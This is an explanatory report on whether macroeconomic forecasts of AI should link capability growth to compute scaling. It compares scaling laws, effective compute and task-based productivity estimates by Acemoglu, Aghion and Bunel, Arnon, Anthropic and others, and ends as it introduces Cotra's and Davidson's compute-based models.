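# Whether macroeconomic models of AI should build in capability growth from compute scaling

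## How economists forecast growth and how AI researchers forecast capability

Macroeconomic models of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how AI will change output, wages and productivity across an economy. Their results differ widely. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses existing estimates of which tasks AI affects to estimate a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year over the next decade, as MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports. In other scenarios, world output grows by 30% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, get growth of that order from GATE, a model in which investment in chips and research determines what AI can do.

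An extra 0.05% of growth a year makes an economy half a percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, while growth of 30% a year makes it nearly fourteen times its original size. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses "explosive growth" to mean anything above 30% a year. According to a summary of that study, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years.

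The two forecasts cover different periods and different AI systems. Acemoglu considers the coming decade and the tasks that researchers already think AI can affect. The 30% figures are for a time when AI can do most of the work that people do now. The growth rates therefore differ because the forecasts assume different levels of capability, meaning which tasks an AI system can do, and how well and how reliably it does them. Most economists take capability as it stands today or assume some rate of improvement, while compute-centric models derive it from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. The question for this report is whether macroeconomic models should build in that derivation, and answering it requires some concepts from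 both fields.

### Growth accounting

Economists commonly write a country's output as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one that gives the weight of capital. In rich countries α is somewhere around a third, roughly the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP): output per combined unit of labour and capital. In growth rates, the equation becomes a sum:

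g(Y) = g(A) + α·g(K) + (1−α)·g(L)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year in which capital grows by 3% and hours worked by 1%. With α at a third, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.67. The other 1.33 points are TFP growth. Economists infer A from whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained, so it includes new inventions and better management as well as errors in the data. US output has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT. Productivity here normally means output per hour, which also rises when each worker has more capital, so TFP has grown more slowly than 2%.

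Anyone who forecasts the effects of AI has to decide where it enters this equation, and the choice can greatly change the forecast. An assistant that helps an accountant finish sooner raises A, a data centre is part of K, and a system that does the accountant's whole job unaided is more like an addition to L. If capital alone grows by 30% a year, output grows by roughly 10%, because capital has a weight of only a third. If AI also counts as labour, and capital and labour both grow by 30%, output grows by 30% even without TFP growth. Potlogea and Ho take the central lesson of the literature on explosive growth to be that people can build AI workers far faster than they can raise and educate human ones.

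### The economy as a set of tasks

The equation above has a single term for labour, but AI replaces labour task by task. Economists who study automation therefore use task-based models, which represent the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. It can also lower the cost of tasks that machines already do.

Hulten's theorem is a shortcut for small changes. A cost saving in one activity raises TFP by that saving times the activity's share of GDP. If AI cuts costs by 20% in tasks that make up 5% of GDP, TFP rises by 1%. Acemoglu bases his estimate on a version of this rule.

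Large changes need something more, because tasks depend on one another. The relevant number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, the scarce input holds back output. Take an economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of one half, which gives

Y = 1 / (0.5/y₁ + 0.5/y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done. Start with both at 1, so that output is 1. Now let machines do the first task in unlimited quantity. Output rises to 2 and stops there, since the second task has not improved. Economists call a task of this kind a bottleneck. If the tasks that machines cannot do made up a twentieth of the economy instead of half, the ceiling would be 20. In such a model it matters less how cheaply AI does the tasks it has mastered than how few tasks remain outside its reach,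 and that is a question about capability.

### Technology from outside the model and from inside it

Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 treats technology as exogenous, which means that the modeller sets its growth rate and nothing that happens in the model economy can change it. If people save more, they build more capital and output rises for a while, but each additional machine adds less than the one before. In the long run, growth in output per worker depends only on the rate the modeller set.

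Paul Romer's model of 1990 makes technology endogenous: determined inside the model. Firms pay researchers to produce ideas, anyone can reuse an idea without using it up, and A grows faster when more people do research. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously in the rich countries without any matching rise in growth. His amended version, known as semi-endogenous growth, can be written as

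g(A) = θ·R^λ·A^(−φ)

Here R is research effort, θ is a constant that sets the scale, and λ measures how much more progress additional effort brings. The last factor is Jones's correction. When φ is positive, ideas get harder to find as A rises, so research effort has to keep growing just to keep the rate of progress steady. GATE applies this equation to chips and to algorithms.

Making technology endogenous can change the shape of a forecast because it allows feedback. In his 2021 study, Davidson uses this feedback to explain ten thousand years of economic history. For most of that time, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth sped up. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and over the last 150 years output per person at the economic frontier has grown at a roughly constant rate. AI raises the possibility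 of restoring the loop, because higher output could buy more chips, and AI running on them could produce more ideas. An economist who feeds a fixed path of AI capability into a model rules out this possibility in advance, whether or not it is realistic.

### Training, inference and the scaling law

AI researchers have their own forecasting tradition, which for a long time had nothing to do with GDP. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn a passage of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters using a large body of text, and inference is running the finished model. In its technical paper on the GATE model, Epoch AI (2025) treats training as a fixed cost, like research and development, because the trained model can be copied without limit, while inference costs money each time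 someone uses the model.

Training and inference compute are easy to approximate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). Inference needs only the first two operations per parameter, so the same amount of compute would let the finished model process roughly 4 trillion tokens. Training and inference compute are partial substitutes, because a model that works longer on a problem often does better. *GATE* estimates that ten to a hundred times more inference compute can replace about ten times more training compute, up to a limit.

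Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by loss, a score for prediction error. If a model assigns probability p to the actual next token, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large text. The team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased model size, data or compute, as long as the other two were not limiting factors. Multiplying compute by ten cut the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude, which made extrapolation seem reasonable.

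Two years later a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind produced the formula that most later work builds on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not wholly predictable: nobody can be certain how a sentence will end. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained it on limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results, which came out as

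L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Three of these letters have already appeared with other meanings. In the growth equation, A is productivity, L is labour and α is the weight of capital. In the scaling law, A is a fitted constant, L is prediction error and α measures how fast error falls as models get bigger. The two alphas are unrelated, although both are about a third.

The formula told Hoffmann and colleagues that the field had been spending its compute badly. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They put part of the discrepancy down to the earlier team's having used one fixed schedule for shrinking the size of the adjustments during training, whatever the length of the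 run, which made short runs look worse than they had to be. To test their advice they built Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, over four times the data and about the same compute. The fitted formula gives these values for the two:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
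| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher's weakness was lack of data, and Chinchilla duly beat it on a wide range of tests.

The constants are less certain than the general shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and got exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 instead of 0.34 and 0.28, and its values for E and β differed significantly from the originals. Halving the data term takes about twelve times the data with the original β and about seven times with the new one, a large difference for anyone budgeting for the next decade. The fitting method is still widely used, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, but the formula has rivals. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues joined size and data. In one test of distant extrapolation from a reduced set of training runs, its error was about a sixth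 of the older formula's, but the two did about equally well when given the full set.

In all of these versions, steady improvement requires repeatedly multiplying compute, which is expensive. With the original constants, halving both penalties takes nearly eight times the parameters and twelve times the data, and hence about ninety times the compute.

### Effective compute

A forecaster who wants to turn money into capability has to allow for cheaper chips and better methods as well as bigger budgets. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, does so by multiplying three quantities: spending on compute, hardware price-performance (the calculation a dollar of chips can buy) and algorithmic progress (improvement in methods that lets the same result be reached with less compute). The product is effective compute, or physical compute multiplied by the gain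 in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, *GATE* reckons that a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the base year, then $100 million of these chips, running flat out for a year, provide

10⁸ dollars × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar × 3 = 3 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP

Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the result, and their growth rates add, much as they do in growth accounting.

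Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach an old score. This measure also resembles a term in growth accounting, because it includes whatever growth in chips doesn't account for, just as TFP includes whatever capital and labour don't account for. It describes past progress well, but forecasting with it requires a separate theory of where better algorithms come from, which is why compute-centric models borrow equations such as Jones's.

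Multiplying the factors also leaves out some interaction between them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. With such methods, part of the gain that a forecaster credits to algorithms would have been impossible without the larger runs. The product also omits data, which has its own term in the scaling law.

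### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether economists should take scaling seriously are often arguing about different questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The questions are whether AI capability will grow, whether compute predicts that growth, and whether a macroeconomic model should include the link between compute and capability.

Recent evidence for near-term growth in capability is strong. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculated that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Loss curves cannot show how far capability will grow or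 how much of the economy's work it will affect.

The acceleration also does not prove that compute is the right predictor. Under the scaling law, each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last, so a sudden speed-up points to a very large jump in physical compute, better methods or data, or some mixture. Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training. It does not measure the effect of the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining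 loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability, but weaker evidence against compute as a predictor, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

Whether a macroeconomic model should include the link between compute and capability depends partly on the model's purpose. Economists routinely take population projections from demographers, even though births respond to income, and a model with fewer components is easier to check. RAND, an American research institute, similarly takes AI capability as given. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them entirely. Readers can easily see what the analysts assumed, but such scenarios cannot show how the economy gets from one world to the other,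 or how a fall in AI investment would delay the transition.

An endogenous link between compute and capability can capture the feedback that occurs when AI raises output or profits enough to change how much compute people buy. But it adds several more uncertain constants to the model, some of them extrapolated far beyond the data behind them, so it is worth including only if the feedback is large within the forecast period. The feedback may hardly matter over two years, even if scaling works, but it could decide the result over twenty. An economist who expects rapid progress from new ideas that owe little to compute would do better to assume a steep path of capability than to derive one from compute.

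## Forecasts that take AI capability as given

Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add about 0.05% a year to productivity growth comes from multiplying a few numbers, none of which depends on how much computing power AI companies will buy. Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much, also without predicting what future AI systems will be able to do. So forecasts can differ a great deal even when none of them accounts for scaling.

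### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity by taking over tasks that people do now, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving the work machines already do, or creating new tasks. His forecast covers the first two. He leaves out improvements to machines' existing work because generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He also leaves out faster scientific progress because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. He thinks new tasks could raise output substantially, but that some, such as making deepfakes or addictive social media, would do harm. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption.

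He estimates the two effects he does count using Hulten's theorem, multiplying the affected tasks' share of GDP by their average cost saving. GDP shares are the right weights because, in a competitive economy, what buyers spend on a task reflects what it contributes to output. Firms will also rearrange their work to use more of a task that has become cheaper, but if the saving is small, this adds almost nothing because the inputs they move were worth nearly as much in their old use.

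The rule can be badly wrong when savings are large. In the earlier example of an economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half, if machines make the first task 10% more productive, output rises by 4.8%, close to the 5% that the theorem predicts. If they make it 100 times as productive, output slightly less than doubles, but keeping the task's weight at one half throughout would predict a tenfold rise. Acemoglu's savings are small enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

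Acemoglu's first input is the share of work that AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rate how much of each of 19,265 tasks AI could perform. The tasks come from O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation. Acemoglu uses a version of these ratings that also counts software that developers might later build on top of existing models. He drops every task rated 50% or less, weights each occupation by its total wages, and concludes that 20% of US work is exposed to AI.

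A firm may still lose money by automating an exposed task. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, would be profitable in 23% of the tasks where it could be used. Acemoglu applies the 23% to all exposed tasks, including those that involve no images. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step", but he had no other source for the figure.

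Acemoglu bases his estimate of the cost saving on experiments. In Noy and Zhang's, professionals using ChatGPT-3.5 finished writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases, 40% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company that was introducing an AI assistant for customer service, and found that staff who had it resolved customers' problems about 14% faster. Acemoglu takes the average, 27%. In another experiment, by Peng and colleagues, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server 56% faster. Acemoglu leaves this result out of his baseline because Copilot had so much training on exactly that kind of job. Since wages are only part of what a task costs, he multiplies the 27% by labour's share of costs in the exposed tasks, 53.5%.

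The whole calculation is then:

- affected share of GDP: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
- average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- TFP gain over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by 0.66% in total over the decade, or a little over 0.06% a year. A draft he circulated in April 2024 had 0.71%, which is what the formula gives with labour's share at 0.57. He estimates that GDP will rise by more than TFP, by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, because firms respond by installing more capital.

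Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments all used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Programmers, for example, can see whether their code runs. In what he calls hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success, so AI has to learn largely by imitating people. He estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy, and supposes that the gain in hard ones is a quarter as large. The average gain then falls to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.80 of its former level, and the ten-year total falls to 0.53%, which gives the figure of 0.05% a year.

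Of these inputs, only the exposure ratings account for future technology, since they include software that did not yet exist. The 27% is based on ChatGPT-3.5 and a customer service tool from the same period, and labour's share is based on data for 2018 to 2022. The 23% excludes any fall in the cost of computing. When Acemoglu assumes that chips keep getting cheaper, the ten-year gain rises to about 0.9%. He leaves this out of his baseline because doubling a chip's capacity does not necessarily halve the cost of a task, which also depends on other inputs and on the limits of current AI designs.

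### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, multiply the same four quantities and get:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, the share worth automating is about 2.2 times his, and the labour saving is about 1.5 times his.

Two of these three changes do not reflect better AI. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated human abilities, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks. The 40% saving includes the programming experiment and uses the 25% gain that customer service staff reached after a few months with the assistant. Only the third change, to 50%, allows for progress. Aghion and Bunel object that the 23% reflects current costs, so using it for a whole decade means assuming that AI will get no cheaper. If the cost of computing falls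 by 22% a year, as Besiroglu and Hobbhahn estimated for recent years, automation would save money in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If it falls by 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%.

Replacing 23% with 50% in Acemoglu's multiplication gives 1.4%. His test with cheaper chips gave 0.9%, so he must have expected falling chip prices to make much less difference than that.

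Even this allowance for progress concerns only price. In a compute-centric model, cheaper chips make existing AI less expensive to run and also let developers train more capable systems with the same money. Aghion and Bunel include only the first effect. In their calculation, AI becomes worth using for more of the tasks it could already do, but the set of tasks it can do stays the same.

Their estimates range from 0.07 percentage points a year with the least favourable values to 1.24 with the most favourable. As a check, they also estimate the gain if AI raised productivity as much as earlier technologies did. It would add 1.3 points a year if it matched electrification in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. This second method doesn't need a list of tasks, but it also makes an assumption about capability, that AI will turn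 out about as useful as electricity or the computer.

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) lets more of the inputs change over time. Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that estimates the economic and budgetary effects of US policy. His starting figure for exposure is 40%, twice Acemoglu's, although both use the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

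Arnon traces the difference to how each of them read the scale. The ratings put tasks into five bands by how much of the task AI could do: none, up to 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. For convenience, Eloundou and colleagues gave the bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task. He counted only tasks above one half, so he excluded the entire band from 50 to 90%. Arnon counts those tasks at 70% and those in the next band at 95%. This choice changes the forecast by a factor of two, nearly as much as a decade of falling computing costs does in Aghion and Bunel's version.

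Arnon then multiplies by the same 23% and finds that AI will affect just under 10% of GDP. He expects this to grow to about 15% over two decades, because the exposed industries are growing faster than the rest and firms will find it profitable to automate more tasks. He assumes that labour savings start at 25% and rise to 40% over the coming decades. He bases his adoption curve on the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, which typically reached 40 to 50% of workers after ten years on the market.

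He projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The effect on growth then fades as firms run out of profitable places to use AI. In his projection, TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 than without AI, and 3.7% higher by 2075. He leaves out any effect of AI on innovation.

Arnon's allowance for better AI is cautious. He projects an average saving of 40% decades from now, which would only match what Noy and Zhang measured with ChatGPT-3.5. Peng and colleagues had already found a 56% saving in programming. An average over many tasks should be lower than the best results in single experiments, but Arnon's projection still leaves little room for AI that does a job unaided.

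| Forecast | Exposed share | Worth automating | Labour saving | TFP gain | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years | Nothing in the baseline beyond new software on existing models |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years | Cost of computing falls by 22% a year |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, then rising | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 | Savings, profitability and adoption rise gradually |

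The 23% figure was measured for one kind of AI at one moment, but the three forecasts apply it to different periods. Acemoglu treats it as the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Aghion and Bunel treat it as the share that would be profitable to automate at current costs. Arnon starts by treating it as the share that firms will eventually automate, then lets it rise.

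In *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) use a more detailed version of this approach. They also start from measured gains in particular tasks, but they calculate productivity gains for each industry before adding them up, so a hospital and a software company can gain by different amounts.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, but its February 2026 outlook makes no separate allowance for a jump in what AI can do. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the boost at 0.1 percentage point for 2026 to 2036, somewhat above Acemoglu's estimate and well below Aghion and Bunel's. Lower immigration, which slows the growth of the labour force, and the fading stimulus from the 2025 tax and spending law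 roughly cancel this boost (CBO, 2026). CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

### An estimate from real conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) uses 100,000 conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, instead of experiments. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. On average, it estimated that a task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

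The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by their wages, and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. They then applied Hulten's theorem, measuring each gain as a logarithm, so a task that shrinks from 60 minutes to 12 counts as ln(60/12) = 1.61. If the whole US economy adopted current models within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, and TFP by about 1.1%.

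That is about seventeen times Acemoglu's figure, although both calculations hold AI at its current level for a decade. Much of the gap comes from the gain per task. With a typical log gain of 1.6, AI can raise productivity by 18% over ten years by speeding up only about a ninth of all paid work. Acemoglu's affected share is 4.6%, less than half of that, so the difference in shares explains only part of the gap. He also excludes tasks that would be unprofitable to automate, whereas Anthropic assumes adoption throughout the economy.

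The 80% saving may be too high, because Claude cannot see the time users spend checking and correcting its work after a conversation ends. Randomised trials have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases tasks took longer with AI. On 1,000 software tasks with known durations, Claude's time estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable given that Claude was given only each task's title and description, but it is weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

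Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, using a million conversations with Claude and a million records of businesses calling Claude from their own software. It reduced each task's gain according to how often Claude succeeded at the task. This lowered the estimated effect on labour productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on the conversations and 1.0 based on business use.

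They then allowed for bottlenecks within jobs. A teacher may prepare lessons faster with AI and still spend as many hours in the classroom. Suppose AI makes half of a job five times as fast and leaves the other half alone. The worker's output then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two halves:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output of the job, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 times |
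| 1 | 2.24 times |
| 1.5 | 2.49 times |

The first estimate used an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of one half, Anthropic estimates 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year. At the same elasticity, correcting for failed tasks gives 0.8 points for conversations and 0.6 for business use. With an elasticity of 1.5, where workers can shift their effort towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the estimates are 2.2 to 2.6 points before that correction.

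How common a task must be before it counts is a less visible choice, but it affects the estimate even more. Many tasks appear only a few times in the million conversations, so the researchers had to set a minimum. They chose 200 conversations because that reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. The agreement between the two baselines is therefore not independent confirmation. A minimum of 15 would have given about 5 points a year. With the same models, the estimate ranges from 0.6 to 5 points a year, depending on how the researchers treat rare tasks, failures and bottlenecks.

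People can also get more out of an unchanged model. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful answer. The November 2025 estimate held both users' skill and the model constant.

### Forecasts that assume a rate of improvement

Other forecasters let AI improve but set the pace themselves. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives the plainest example. It uses a task-based model in which AI capability, A, grows at a constant rate g:

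A(t) = A(0)·e^(g·t)

If g is 0.3 a year, AI's productivity in the tasks it can do doubles every 2.3 years. The cost of using AI falls at another constant rate, and the share of tasks it can take over is capped at 40 to 80%. The model separates what AI can do from what firms use it for, because firms also have to pay for checking its output, legal liability and changes to their systems.

The paper describes itself as "a stress test, not a forecast". Bank regulators can similarly test whether banks would survive a collapse in house prices without predicting that prices will collapse. An assumed growth rate suits that purpose. But the paper is about an economy in which rapid AI adoption leaves too little demand for goods, and AI companies in that economy might well earn and invest less. Because the growth rate g is set outside the model, capability keeps growing at the same speed however bad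 the slump.

A forecaster can also take the productivity growth rate from a survey. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), a team at Yale used the predictions of economists, technologists and others to build a scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. After five years, the economy would produce about 3.5% more per hour than on the old trend. The team entered this path into a small macroeconomic model to estimate its effect on the federal deficit. The survey draws on people who follow AI closely, but its average answer combines their beliefs about capability, adoption and the economy. If AI improved faster than they expected, forecasters could not tell from the 2.5% figure how much to revise it.

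*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, runs four scenarios through a ten-year model of the economy and the federal budget. The model includes some unusual consequences of AI, such as longer lives and higher defence spending. GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable, so the budget results depend mainly on a growth rate that would have to come from a theory of AI.

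A talk summary published by MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, describes a forecast by Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, and at least one co-author. They project recent trends in spending on software, software research and other intangible assets, and conclude that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. This forecast is closer to a compute-centric model than the others are, because spending drives the result. But the spending goes into firms' software and knowledge, and they do not work out what tasks the resulting AI could do.

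Scenarios can also go far beyond past experience. Acemoglu cites work by Korinek and Suh in which GDP grows by 100% over ten years in the baseline, or about 7% a year. In a more aggressive scenario, where AI can do essentially everything people do, GDP grows by 300%, or about 15% a year. A pension planner can learn a good deal by comparing these paths with the CBO's 1.8% without knowing which is right. The planner would also need some idea of how likely each path is to decide how much to spend preparing for it.

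Some economists mention computing trends without deriving capability from them. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published forecasts, records that Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements discuss computational resources doubling every six months. The table lists nothing about computing trends for Acemoglu's 2024 draft, although the published version includes the test with cheaper chips.

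### The case for holding capability fixed

Acemoglu thinks accurate estimates of his inputs are impossible, but he values the formula because anyone with a larger forecast must say which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save in them. Since the inputs come from published studies, other people can check them. Arnon was able to find the reason for a twofold difference in exposure by comparing two readings of the same ratings, which he could not have done with a guess about the abilities of AI systems in 2034.

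The ten-year horizon also makes future inventions less important, because firms take a long time to use the inventions they already have. Aghion and Bunel give the example of electricity. Early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, so the machines had to stand within its reach. Factories at first kept this layout when they replaced the steam engine with a dynamo. Owners could arrange the factory around the work only once each machine had its own motor, from the 1910s, which led to the assembly line and a surge in productivity. The process took about thirty years. If AI requires similar reorganisation, much of the gain over the next decade will depend on how firms use tools that exist now.

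Haskel's figures fit this view. European firms can generally buy the same AI as American ones, yet he projects a gain for Europe less than a third as large as the American one. These are projections, so they do not prove that adoption matters more than capability, but they show how much forecasts can vary even when the technology is the same.

Economists also have no special skill at predicting inventions, but they do know how to add up cost savings across an economy. A forecast that stops there is easy to interpret as a rough estimate of what we would gain from the AI we have. That estimate is useful even if AI improves, because a government can compare it with later data and a modeller can use it as a starting point.

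The problem arises when people read the result as a forecast of the next ten years, because holding capability fixed then amounts to predicting that it won't grow. This sets g to zero in the equation from the stress test. The studies behind the inputs don't support that value. They measured what particular models could do in particular months and were not designed to measure how fast models were improving.

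Anthropic acknowledges that capability is unlikely to stay fixed, and suggests treating its estimate as an approximate lower bound. Its revised estimate was out of date before publication, because it uses conversations from mid-November 2025, just before the company released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete on half of its attempts. Anthropic gives this figure as 2 hours for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. Completing longer tasks in a test may not bring proportionate gains in an office, but a forecast for 2035 that leaves out such changes needs a reason to expect them to stop or not to matter.

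Slow adoption is a weaker reason to hold AI capability fixed in a forecast than it seems, because late adopters get later models. Suppose that half of all firms adopt AI over ten years, while the saving in an affected task rises from 25% to 50%. Most firms use AI over the internet, so early adopters can switch to the newer models too. By the end of the decade, the average saving in that task across all firms is 25%, twice the 12.5% forecast with fixed technology. Slow adoption limits the gains in both cases, but it doesn't cancel the effect of better models. The case for holding capability fixed is stronger for firms that have to rebuild their operations around each new generation of AI, since they may keep an old one for years.

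Acemoglu also predicts AI capability when he estimates the gains in hard tasks. He may be right that AI learns slowly where nobody can measure success, but his lower figure holds only if the gain in those tasks stays at a quarter of the gain in easy ones for ten years. His decision to leave out faster science likewise depends on a judgement about what AI will be able to do and how quickly laboratories can test its ideas.

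A forecast with fixed capability can also be too high. Anthropic's first estimate fell by about half when its researchers allowed for failed tasks and bottlenecks, although the AI models had not changed. If a forecaster starts with an inflated estimate of what AI saves now, adding progress makes the error larger. An economist who accepts that g should be positive can still choose between Arnon's gradual rise in savings, the average answer in a survey and a rate derived from compute. To justify a rate derived from compute, a modeller has to connect compute to the tasks that AI will be able to take over.

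## Davidson's model: from training compute to automated tasks

To connect compute to tasks, a modeller needs to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that can do people's work. Cotra (2020) made such an estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by comparing AI systems with brains. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Her method treats compute as a key bottleneck, so it forecasts transformative AI by estimating when somebody will be able to afford a big enough training run (Epoch AI, *Grokking Bioanchors*).

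Comparisons with biology give a very wide range of answers. A common estimate of the human brain's speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a thirty-year-old's brain has done about 10²⁴ operations, fewer than the largest known training run of mid-2022. But AI may need far more practice than a child does, especially at work whose results take a long time to appear. A model trained to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run year-long projects might need a year of activity for each lesson. A year has about 30 million seconds, so replacing one-second lessons with year-long ones would take 30 million times as much compute for a model of the same size. Cotra weighed several comparisons of this kind and arrived at a median of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

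She expected spending, chips and algorithms each to double about every two and a half years, so effective compute would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Her forecast gives a date for transformative AI but little information about the economy in the years before it. Davidson's 2023 study adds a second, lower threshold, for AI that can do a fifth of people's cognitive work, and a model of the economy to estimate the time between the two. He calls this period takeoff.

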